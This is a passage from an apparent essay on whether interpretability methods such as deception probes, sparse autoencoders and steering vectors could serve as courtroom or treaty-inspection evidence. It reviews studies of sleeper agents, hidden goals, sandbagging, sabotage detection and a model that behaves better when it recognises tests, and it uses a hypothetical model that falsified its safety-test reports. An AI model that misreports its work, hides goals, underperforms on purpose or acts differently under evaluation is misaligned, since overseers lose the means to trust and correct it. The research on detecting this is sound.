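3. They labelled each deceptive example y = 1 and each honest one y = 0, and fitted a logistic regression. This turns an activation h into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)). Training picks the w and b that minimise −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖². The sum grows quickly when the probe is confidently wrong. The λ term discourages large weights, which often come from fitting accidents in a small dataset.
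4. To judge a new reply, they averaged over its tokens to get a single score.

An inspector must then choose a threshold, usually by running the probe on cases known to be innocent and setting the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them score higher. With that threshold fixed, the inspector must test the probe on labelled cases that played no part in the earlier steps. Researchers often stop before choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, which doesn't require one. The AUROC is fine for comparing methods, but an inspector has to decide whether to accuse somebody, and so needs to know the error rates at a particular threshold.

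Some probes are even simpler. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The team paired questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, and used the difference between the average activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. They built the probe without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet it detected the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. Barez and colleagues present this as a fair use of a probe, since a safety filter only has to detect something, not explain it.

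### What changed in probing practice

Probing in 2026 is not what it was in 2016, and the defender has to show that the changes left the principle alone.

Control tasks came in 2019. John Hewitt and Percy Liang pointed out that a flexible classifier can score well by memorising its training data, even if the activations say nothing about the property. Their remedy was to shuffle the question. The analyst gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe on those, and subtracts:

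selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time on the real labels. If it is also right 85% of the time on random labels, its selectivity is 5 points and the result means very little, but if it is right only 55% of the time on them, its selectivity is 35 points and the activations probably carry the property. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov added a related measure, which scores a probe on how accurately and how simply it extracts a property. Both changes refined the principle by specifying when a high score counts as evidence, and they favoured the simplest probes, because a weighted sum can memorise less.

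A model can hold information without using it, and this was a more serious problem for probing. Researchers had to stop treating a probe's success as a sign that the model uses the information, though the probe's score remained valid. They no longer need that inference because they can test use directly. One such test is amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The analyst ablates the probe's direction, fits another probe to what is left, ablates that direction too, and keeps going to remove every linear trace of the property. A nonlinear copy may still survive.

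Activation patching tests the converse, whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. The analyst takes one input with the property and one without, whose activations are h₁ and h₂, and replaces only the part of h₂ along the probe's unit direction v with the matching part of h₁, so that h₂ becomes h₂ + ((h₁ − h₂)·v)v. If the output moves towards the property, the model uses what the probe found. Inspectors in our treaty case could take h₁ from a run in which the model had certainly lost track of the early trials, patch it into the disputed run, and check whether the false report changed.

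A third group of changes, from 2025 and 2026, affects how probes handle long texts. Averaging over every token works for a one-sentence reply, but a single lie barely changes the average of a long transcript. Attention probes learn how much weight to give each token. In the basic form, the score is Σ aₜ(w·hₜ), where the weights aₜ are positive, add up to one, and depend on the activations hₜ. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) lists the variants that followed. Alex McKenzie and colleagues built versions that take the highest-scoring position or score the text in windows, and János Kramár and colleagues adapted such probes to long contexts for Google's Gemini models. Others combined several layers.

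Most of this is refinement, because the analyst still fits a classifier to labelled activations and tests it on new ones. But a method can be refined until the original argument for it no longer applies. A linear probe is easy to trust partly because it is too simple to work out the property by itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built a probe that contains a small transformer. For one model it has about 7.3 million trainable parameters, roughly 300 times the 24,582 in a set of six linear probes on the same model. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues found that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement whatever mechanism the analyst has in mind. Acceptance of linear probes should therefore not carry over automatically to a probe this much larger.

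A defender of the simpler methods mostly doesn't need the larger probes. On larger models, the four probe designs that Hollinsworth and colleagues compared scored within 0.05 AUROC of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probe scored 0.89 and the two most elaborate designs scored 0.98.

The field also has something close to an agreed procedure for probing, but not for sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues ask analysts to report control tasks, use the simplest adequate probe, run causal tests, show results across layers, distinguish information that is present in a model from information the model uses, and repeat the work with different random seeds and data splits. A California judge deciding whether analysts followed correct scientific procedures could reasonably start from that list.

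The same survey lists showing that a property is encoded and triage before further analysis as proper uses of probes. It lists "Evaluating alignment or safety based on probing results" as improper, and a breach finding under a safety treaty closely resembles that use. The survey also excludes probing on its own from mechanistic interpretability, because probing does not explain a mechanism. A lawyer could argue that specialists in mechanisms are therefore the wrong community to ask about probes, or that they are the right one and their survey already counts against using probes to find a breach.

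### Deception probes

Researchers could accept linear probes for detecting a text's language or topic and still reject them for detecting lies. The breach in our treaty case depends on deception, and the 2026 results on detecting it are mixed.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in February 2026, varying the choices in the recipe above, and measured how much each choice affected performance. The choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation. "Prompt" here means the pair of instructions in the training data, such as the request to pretend to be a deceptive person. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. When they repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%.

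A factor explains more variation when researchers vary it more. Here they had 57 pairs of instructions but looked at only three layers, so the results may overstate how much the instructions matter relative to the layer. Even so, the wording of one sentence, which a report might put in an appendix or leave out, can largely determine what a deception probe detects.

The standard prompt's AUROC averaged 0.689 across the ten deception datasets that the researchers used. It ranged from 0.984, where the researchers had told the model outright to lie in a game, down to 0.374, which is worse than guessing, where the model was under pressure to deny facts it knew. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting things. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about the software problems of the 737 MAX, the model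 told the truth and the probe flagged it as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned to detect something like departure from what the role called for, so an inspector using it might accuse an honest model of lying.

Different prompts suited different kinds of lie. The best single probe raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the results. When they fixed the type of lie in advance, using artificial data, the probe designed for it ranked in the top three of 16 in only half the cases.

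The defender can answer that the information is in the activations and a simple probe can find it, but analysts haven't had the right examples to train on. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar gap using a different model, Mistral Small 3.1. Their ordinary logistic probe averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.84 on one type of lie to 0.13 on another, in which models falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. More complex designs helped only in some cases.

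In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested better training data in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The lead author checked the 8,916 responses by hand, and the researchers then applied probes from earlier work to them.

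At first most of the probes looked good, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers came after a role-play instruction and all the true ones after a neutral instruction, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the role-play. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same role-play instruction. They also built tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In the compliance test, the model is asked to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, so "(13)" is true but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" is false but obeys it.

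These are some of the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Different instructions | Same role-play instruction | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The answer to "Did you lie?" after each reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
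| One question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes and no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements, some with an instruction to answer falsely (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 means that the probe almost always rated the obedient falsehood as more truthful than the disobedient truth, because it had learned to recognise obedience. The single-question probe in the table is related to the one that detected sleeper agents with over 99% ranking accuracy, but here it does worse than guessing on two of the three tests.

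The last row, also a linear probe, is probably the defender's best evidence. The probe improved mainly because its training data included added examples in which the instruction demands a false answer. The principle held, and better implementation fixed the failures. However, von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the same confusions that their tests measure, and they say the perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. They also expect more confusions to turn up. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests almost perfectly, then scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instruction. The researchers do not know what misled it. They conclude that current lie-detection probes are "far from reliable".

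The researchers also had to define a lie, and a treaty would have to do the same. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role. By that definition, a model playing a flat-earther on request is lying, though few judges would call that deception.

### Sabotage detection and the word "knowingly"

Hollinsworth and colleagues published the most encouraging results in October 2026. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood, and trained probes on nearly all of them. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to also do something harmful. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", inserted the answers yes and no in turn, and took the difference between the probe's scores. The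 best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of environments, SHADE-Arena, and 98.0% on another, BashArena. The best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%, and used much more computing power. The probes were still improving as the researchers added training data.

The researchers chose to detect knowing falsehoods because intent is harder to establish, and a treaty drafter may want to do the same. A model states a knowing falsehood when it asserts something it believes is false. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: clear evidence in its context, such as a tool's output; reliable statements of the belief once they remove whatever pressure the model is under; or training that required it to absorb the belief.

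Nearly all of the training data relies on the first kind of evidence. In the treaty case, the logs of the failed trials were in the model's context, so by this standard the model believed that trials had failed and its report was knowingly false. But the accused state's defence is that the model had lost track of those logs. The inspectors cannot easily tell forgetting from lying with a probe trained on labels that treat whatever is in a model's context as known.

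The researchers did test beliefs that nobody could read off a transcript. They used eight models, each previously trained to have a hidden goal and to deny it, so the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another. The probes told the two apart with an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, and did worst, at 63%, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Inspectors who have only the logs lack this kind of evidence about whether a denial is true. But a much cruder method did about as well. It asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities the model assigned to admitting and denying a lie. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the most elaborate probe.

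Hollinsworth and colleagues also set their thresholds on the same data they were testing on, which makes their detection rates somewhat optimistic. They say false positives are a likely obstacle to real use. In the long BashArena runs, they got too many false positives until they asked the agent more specifically about "a hidden side task". They knew there was a side task to ask about, which an inspector wouldn't know.

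### What a 1% false positive rate does over a long record

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) report error rates at fixed thresholds. They gave nine models everyday computer tasks, such as returning an online purchase, under pressures such as a notice from someone in authority or a corrupted file. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done and judged whether the report was materially misleading, regardless of the agent's intent. Deception rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

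The researchers trained a linear probe to detect outright false claims and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of them deceptive. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% (7 of 37) at 1%. With so few deceptive runs, the true detection rate at the stricter threshold could be from about 10% to 34%.

The catch rate is calculated per run, and a run counts as caught if any token in it scores above the threshold. The false positive rate is calculated per turn, using only turns in which nothing deceptive happens, which the researchers call neutral turns. A run has 16 turns on average, so a model that never deceives has many chances to be wrongly flagged in each run.

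If each turn in a 20-turn record has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting through all 20 without one is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so 18.2% of innocent records would contain at least one false alarm. If inspectors screen 10,000 models, one record each, and 1 in 100 is guilty, they flag 19 of the 100 guilty models and about 1,803 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Roughly one flag in 96 is correct, so a flag raises the chance that a model is guilty from 1% to 1.04%.

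| False positive rate per neutral turn | Guilty runs caught | Innocent 20-turn records flagged, if turns are independent | Share of flags that are right, if 1 model in 100 is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 100% | 64.2% | 1.6% |

The independence assumption is too pessimistic. If a probe reacts to fiction, it will tend to react on every turn of a fictional record and on no turn of most others, so its false alarms bunch together in fewer records. The AUROC shows that something like this must have happened. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.979, which means that an innocent record outscored a guilty one in at most 2.1% of pairs. Because 81.1% of guilty records scored below the threshold, every innocent record above it outscored at least 81.1% of the guilty ones. So if they computed the AUROC over whole runs, as their counts of deceptive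 and honest runs suggest, at most 0.021 ÷ 0.811 = 2.6% of innocent records scored above the threshold, compared with the 18.2% estimated by assuming independence.

With that figure, about 7% of the flags in the screening example would be right. In the best case, where all the false alarms fall within 1% of the innocent records, the share rises only to 16%.

The defender can fairly reply that treaty inspectors would not screen thousands of models at random. In the case of the falsified safety tests, they already know from the logs that the report was false, and they apply the probe to one statement. If they initially think a lie and a mistake are equally likely, and the probe flags 18.9% of lies and 1% of mistakes, a flag raises the probability of a lie from 50% to 95%.

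Neither number quite fits this use. The 18.9% is the catch rate for a whole run, and the rate for a single statement could be lower. The 1% was measured on neutral turns, which resemble lies much less than an honest but false test report does. If the probe flagged 10% of honest mistakes, the same flag would imply only a 65% probability of a lie.

Zhang and colleagues did not have access to Gemini's internals, so they replayed its transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. Their results, which they call preliminary, therefore concern how one model processes a record of another's behavior. Treaty inspectors with a copy of the accused model could do better, but they would have to train a new probe on that model and measure how often it flags honest mistakes, using test cases where the model is known for certain to have been mistaken.

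## The case for judging measured accuracy instead of acceptance

Supporters of the third position argue that courts look to general acceptance only because judges cannot measure a method's accuracy themselves, so once somebody has measured it, the measurement should count for more. For example, an inspector who had run a probe on several hundred honest mistakes and counted how many it flagged would have little need to ask whether researchers generally accept probes. Under this rule, a new method with a good validation study would outrank an old method that lacks one.

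For interpretability, the two approaches can give opposite results. At the end of 2024, the best-known AI companies backed sparse autoencoders, but nobody could check the autoencoders' readings against known answers. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October 2026 were too new to have such backing, but they came with the test on models that deny a hidden goal. One of the probes caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones. If a lie and an honest denial were equally likely beforehand, a flag would raise the probability of a lie to about 97%. These figures come from a single pair of models, with a threshold set on data of the same kind, and would probably be worse elsewhere. Even so, a court that asked for error rates would prefer the probe, although counting supporters would have favored the autoencoder.

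### Foundational validity

The argument comes mainly from forensic science, where courts admitted many methods long before anyone had measured how often they were right. In 2015 President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what more could make forensic evidence reliable. PCAST replied with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review of methods for comparing samples such as fingerprints, bite marks and shoeprints from a crime scene with those from a suspect.

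PCAST's central idea was foundational validity. A method has it if empirical studies show three things:

- The method is repeatable, so the same examiner gets the same result again.
- It is reproducible, so different examiners get the same result.
- It is accurate, with error rates that somebody has measured under conditions suited to its intended use.

PCAST treated validity as applied separately, as the question of whether the examiner in the case could use the method reliably and did so. It also held that neither experience nor professional practice can substitute for foundational validity. That excludes much of the evidence of acceptance a Frye court would hear, since longtime practitioners of a technique will usually vouch for it.

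Many forensic methods depend on the examiner's judgement. PCAST wrote in an addendum that the only way to validate such a method is to see how often examiners get the right answer. In what it called a black-box test, testers give examiners samples whose source the testers know, and count the errors. The examiner is the black box because the testers do not need to know how she reaches her conclusions.

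The council sorted seven methods in this way. PCAST's slides list two with clear empirical support, three with no empirical tests, one with a single properly designed test, and one whose reliability researchers had established only within a limited range. Fingerprint comparison was among the methods that passed, even though examiners made errors. In an FBI study, examiners comparing prints from different people declared 6 false matches in 3,628 comparisons that reached a conclusion, or about 1 in 605. PCAST quoted 1 in 306, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence. For a study by another crime laboratory, the same calculation gave 1 in 18. According to Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics*, the council called the false positive rate "substantial" and probably higher than many jurors would expect.

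Prosecutors objected to the PCAST report. Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, points out that accredited laboratories have procedures for catching an individual analyst's errors, and that the studies PCAST relied on left these out. The real error rate is therefore probably lower than the published one. He adds that the council missed a calculation error in one fingerprint study. His complaint about checking is reasonable, but it supports a better test, in which the whole laboratory procedure is tried on cases with known answers. For interpretability, that would mean testing the analyst and the tool together, including the analyst's choices of layer and threshold.

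A black-box test would also let a court avoid the argument over whether an autoencoder component labelled "deception" represents deception. Testers could give analysts a set of false statements, some lies and some honest mistakes, and count how often the analysts' readings picked out the lies. If the analysts were nearly always right, a court could rely on them even while researchers still disagreed about the label.

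### Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707

PCAST's work led indirectly to the current federal rule on expert testimony. Daniel Capra, the reporter of the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, describes this in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). In 2016 Eric Lander, PCAST's co-chair, phoned him to ask for a committee note setting standards for forensic testimony. Capra explained that the committee can write a note only when it changes a rule. Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and attach the note to that change.

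Capra went further and drafted a new federal rule requiring foundational validity. It would have admitted forensic testimony only where empirical studies, done under conditions appropriate to the method's use, showed the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The committee rejected it because it overlapped with Rule 702, did not define "forensic" and singled out one group of experts. The committee also rejected a long note of detailed scientific standards, partly because new science might soon make it outdated.

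The compromise was the 2023 wording about reliable application, with a note aimed at forensic experts. Under the note, judges should receive an estimate of the method's error rate "where possible", based "where appropriate" on studies of how often the method gives accurate results. These qualifications let a judge admit a method that nobody has tested. Capra also reports that most courts had kept to their precedents despite PCAST's report and an earlier one from the National Academy of Sciences. *Daubert* lists error rates among its factors, yet *How trial judges should think about forensic science evidence*, an article for judges, warns that scientific tests still give no reliable basis for estimating the accuracy of most forensic methods that American courts have admitted. The wording of federal law therefore leans towards measured accuracy, but federal judges have often deferred to what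 earlier judges accepted.

Capra's preferred remedy was a ban on overstatement. In a digest of reported federal criminal cases, he found that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of the cases. The risk is at least as great for interpretability, where an expert can easily go from reporting a probe score to claiming that a model lied. A validation study limits that risk by defining what the expert can say. The expert can testify that the probe flagged the statement, and that it flags 3% of honest statements of this kind.

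Rule 702 applies when an inspector testifies about a probe. It is less clear what happens when a technician who only pressed a button gives the court a printed score or a verbalizer's description. Proposed Rule 707 would hold AI output offered without an expert to the same reliability standards. According to Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, the drafting committee set the proposal aside for more study in May 2026 and heard expert panels on it in October, and by 3 November officials were moving towards shelving the project.

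The draft is still a useful guide to how the drafters weigh accuracy against explanation. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) prints it with a proposed note, under which a court should usually find an AI process's reliability unproven if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The party offering the result may overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. Probes and verbalizers would need this exception, since analysts often cannot say why a fitted direction separates lies from truth. The note also tells judges to ask whether the process was validated in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it.

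### Judging interpretability by practical tasks

Some interpretability researchers have come to a similar view for reasons unrelated to courts. Google DeepMind's team now wants its field to judge methods by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal, usually one that concerns future models. The team's test for choosing a proxy task is whether success on it would convince you that you had made progress. Reconstruction error, the team's old measure for sparse autoencoders, fails that test.

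A proxy task can also test a claim about how a model works. If one direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, ablating that direction should make the model comply. If the model still refuses, the researcher has to give up the claim.

This is close to PCAST's position, since both judge a method by its results on cases that someone can check. But the researchers want to know which method to work on for the next year, while a court wants to know how often a method wrongly implicates innocent people. A method could beat all its rivals on a practical task and still have a false positive rate that no court should tolerate. The team also warns that people who optimise for a proxy task can end up fitting its quirks. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases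 but miss any model that lied without writing such a statement.

### Auditing games

An auditing game is the closest thing interpretability has to a black-box test. One group of researchers trains a hidden goal or behaviour into a model, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue whatever the scoring system in its training would reward, including that system's supposed biases, and to hide that it was doing so. Of the four teams that then investigated, the three with the model's weights and training data found its hidden goal by using sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal. Google DeepMind's team cites the game as a proxy task that captures the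 purpose of interpretability.

The study provides only limited validation. It tested one model, which had the problem the teams were looking for, so it cannot be used to estimate a false positive rate. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so it is hard to say how much the weights contributed.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Its red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify which ones. The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbaggers from the ordinary models. Training a model on a single correct worked answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too. Treating any such improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore lead to some false accusations,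 which a game with only sandbagging models could not have revealed.

In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that methods that read a model's internals did not help an auditing agent. The agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts and collected its answers. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not improve the agent's conclusions. So a probe's error rate when tested alone may be a poor guide to the error rate of an investigation that uses it.

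Other results from the same year point the other way, including one in which Anthropic's auditor succeeded with a natural language autoencoder. A team led by Cooney found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later made them work in the same setting with a much larger training set. Measured accuracy can change as fast as opinion does. But each measurement applies to a particular version of a method, so a court can see which version achieved it.

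### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Validation is harder when a model can recognise tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its 2025 models, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested. They derived a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, then subtracted the vector while the model took the tests again. Measured misalignment rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate tool, did no better than this vector.

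The result is good evidence against the original score. A 0% score that rises when researchers suppress one internal signal cannot show that a model is safe, and a regulator who had relied on it would have good reason to reopen the matter.

It is much weaker evidence for the 8%. The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. The subtraction may also have disturbed the model in other ways, causing bad behaviour unrelated to tests, in which case the true rate could be lower. Google DeepMind's team calls this the core difficulty of such work. An inspector could check by subtracting other vectors of the same length and confirming that the steered model still does ordinary tasks well. If arbitrary vectors also raised the rate to 8%, the finding would fail.

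Even with those controls, the 8% comes from a model that Anthropic had altered by subtracting the vector, and customers never used that version. Our treaty bans deploying a model that knowingly falsifies its test results, and the steered runs would show only what the altered copy did. They would be directly relevant to a breach if the treaty instead banned models with a *disposition* to misbehave.

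The case also casts some doubt on validation studies in general, because researchers measure a lie detector's error rates on staged lies, and a model that recognises the staging may process a staged lie differently from a real one.

### Planted goals, scarce cases and interested testers

Critics of auditing games argue that a planted goal may not resemble one that arises by itself. AuditBench partly supports them, because the agent caught models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents more easily than models that learned it from demonstrations. If the detection rate depends on how a goal was planted, nobody can be confident of the rate for goals that arise by themselves. The transcripts used for Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are also largely artificial, and only 5.5% of them contain any of the model's reasoning, although today's agents reason at length.

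A defender can reply that planted goals still provide a useful minimum, because a court has no reason to trust a method on other goals if it misses those planted in a laboratory. The false positive rate also depends less on planting, because models often make honest mistakes. Testers can produce more of these mistakes, and be certain they are honest, by withholding facts the model would need to answer correctly.

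Guilty cases with a known answer are also scarce. If a method correctly identifies all of eight guilty models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 69% at 95% confidence, because a method with that rate would get all eight right about 5% of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Showing a detection rate above 90% at the same confidence would take 29 guilty models without a miss. Thousands of transcripts from the same eight models would not solve this, because all the transcripts from one model share whatever trace its training left. AuditBench's 56 models are an improvement, but they cover only 14 behaviours.

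Innocent cases are easier to collect, and they matter more for a breach finding. To show with 95% confidence that a method flags fewer than 1% of honest mistakes, testers must run it on 299 independent honest mistakes without a false alarm, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A well-funded inspectorate could do that for a single model.

Who does the testing also matters. Anthropic staff ran or led the hidden-goal game, the natural language autoencoder experiment and the Sonnet 4.5 steering, all on Anthropic's own models. Developers know their models best, but they also choose which goals to plant and which results to publish. Under Furman's draft note, judges would therefore ask whether the opposing party and independent evaluators can access the system, for instance through research licences. The UK institute's game shows that a public body can run such tests. A treaty inspectorate could go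 further by keeping its test models secret until analysts had committed to a method and a threshold.

A more serious problem than any of these objections is that a judge has to recognise a bad validation study, which takes us back to Frye. The deception probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined looked accurate at first, and it took specialists to notice that they might only be detecting role-play. So a court that cares about accuracy still needs the field's opinion, but it can ask the narrower question of whether the validation study was sound. Researchers who disagree about what sparse autoencoders reveal could often agree on that.

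### Leads and proof

How much accuracy a method needs depends on how inspectors use its result. Suppose they screen 10,000 models, of which 100 are guilty, with a probe that catches 94% of the guilty and flags 3% of the innocent, the rates in the hidden-goal test. The probe would flag 94 guilty models and 297 innocent ones. Only 24% of the flags would be right, so a flag alone would be poor proof of guilt. But the flags would be very useful as leads, because the inspectors could investigate 391 models instead of 10,000 and miss only six of the guilty ones.

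A lead does not need a low error rate if inspectors confirm it with independent evidence. In the hidden-goal game, a team could start from an autoencoder component and then search the training data for documents that taught the model its goal. The team could present those documents as evidence in court without having to defend the autoencoder. Police in the United States have long used polygraphs this way, to decide whom to question, although most courts exclude the results.

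The inspectors in the case of the falsified safety tests could treat a high probe score as a reason to investigate further. They could search the developer's training data for examples that rewarded clean reports regardless of what the logs contained. They could also rerun the evaluation many times with the failed trials placed immediately before the request for a report, so the model could hardly lose track of them. If the model still reported no failures, anyone with a copy of the model could repeat the result, and the inspectors could present it without mentioning the probe.

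That would be strong evidence of how the model behaves when the failures are easy to see. It would not show whether the model had lost track of them in the original run, and if the treaty requires proof of that, the inspectors may have only the activations. They would then be using the probe as proof, and testers who work for neither side would have to measure its false positive rate on honest mistakes. The 3% that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured is probably the closest published figure, but it concerns models denying a hidden goal, not misreporting a long series of trials.

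## How courts have applied general acceptance to methods that kept changing

An error rate applies to the version of a method that was tested, but researchers can accept something much broader, such as linear probes in general. The three positions disagree partly over what researchers have to accept. Sceptics ask whether researchers accept what a particular reading is supposed to prove, while defenders of the older methods ask whether researchers accept the principle. The judges in Frye referred only to the field to which a method belongs, so later judges have had to decide how broadly to describe a method and who belongs to its field.

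The best record of how courts have applied general acceptance to changing methods comes from DNA typing. Laboratories replaced its chemistry and software several times between 1990 and 2020, and courts kept admitting the results.

### The chemistry and the statistics of DNA typing

A forensic laboratory examines a dozen or more places in the genome where a short sequence repeats many times, because the number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone has two versions of each place, one from each parent. The analyst extracts DNA from a sample, measures how much there is, and copies these places with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which roughly doubles the number of copies in each cycle. A machine then sorts the copies by size and plots them as peaks on a chart.

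If the peaks match a suspect's, the analyst estimates how rare the profile is using the product rule, which multiplies the profile's frequencies at each place. If one person in ten shares the suspect's profile at each of nine places, and the places are independent, one person in a billion shares all nine.

California courts hesitated at first over both the chemistry and the statistics of DNA typing. Michael Pizarro was convicted of murder and rape in 1990, when the FBI used an older method that compared long fragments of DNA. The California Court of Appeal sent the case back in 1992 for a thorough hearing on whether scientists accepted the FBI's procedure, as it recounts in *P. v. Pizarro*. The hearing, held in 1998, raised several new questions about reliability. By 1999, laboratories were using a PCR kit.

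Population geneticists disagreed about the statistics. Some argued that the product rule could mislead when a population contains subgroups that mostly marry among themselves, since a DNA variant that is rare overall may be common in one subgroup. In 1992 an appeals court held that this disagreement prevented general acceptance. In *People v. Soto* (1999), the California Supreme Court found that later science, most notably a 1996 National Research Council report, had superseded the dispute, and it approved the rule.

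Disagreement among specialists was enough to keep the evidence out, as sceptics of interpretability would want, but the exclusion was temporary. Geneticists could settle the disagreement by measuring how common each genetic variant was in the population subgroups. Interpretability researchers have no comparable way to settle whether a sparse autoencoder component represents deception.

### When a new kit counted as a new technique

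Once courts had accepted the basic science of DNA typing, they readily accepted new kits. In *The People v. Hill* (2001), the California Court of Appeal that had been the state's first to approve DNA typing, in 1991, described the methodology as fundamentally the same but more refined. It held that the Profiler Plus kit involved no new scientific technique, so the prosecution did not have to show at a Kelly hearing that scientists accepted the kit. In *People v. Jackson* (2008), the defendant challenged the use of a later kit, Identifiler, without such a hearing. *DNA Evidence and Discovery* (2018), a set of training slides, says courts need not judge a technique case by case once an appeals court has approved it. It lists *Jackson* among the cases that make a first-step Kelly hearing unnecessary for this kind of PCR testing.

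In 2012, the California Court of Appeal described in *People v. Stevey* a "steady stream" of decisions accepting more and more kits and improved methods. The case concerned Y-STR typing, which looks only at the Y chromosome and so can pick out a man's DNA in a sample that is mostly a woman's. Apparently no California court had faced a challenge to it before, although other states had used it routinely for more than a decade. Stanford Law School's *"New" DNA Test Upheld in California* (2012) reports that the court still required no hearing, because the prosecution had offered "no new science, no breakthrough technology, and no untested kits or tests".

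This leniency was reasonable for a kit because a laboratory can type the same blood sample with the old kit and the new one and see whether the profiles agree. The exemption also covered only the first part of the Kelly test, so a defendant could still argue that the analyst had used the kit incorrectly.

A defendant could also accept the technique and dispute its use on a harder kind of sample. In *People v. Henderson*, the sample may have come from three men, and the defence argued that scientists had not generally accepted capillary electrophoresis, the standard way of sorting copied DNA by size, for samples from several people. The trial judge considered that narrower question, rather than relying on the method's acceptance for one person's DNA, and found that scientists had generally accepted it for mixed samples.

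According to a summary by the law firm Greg Hill & Associates, the prosecution in *People v. Davis* (2022) also had to satisfy every part of the Kelly test for STRmix, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed sample points to a suspect, and it did. The difference from the kits is probably that a kit produces peaks for an analyst to interpret, while STRmix does much of the interpreting.

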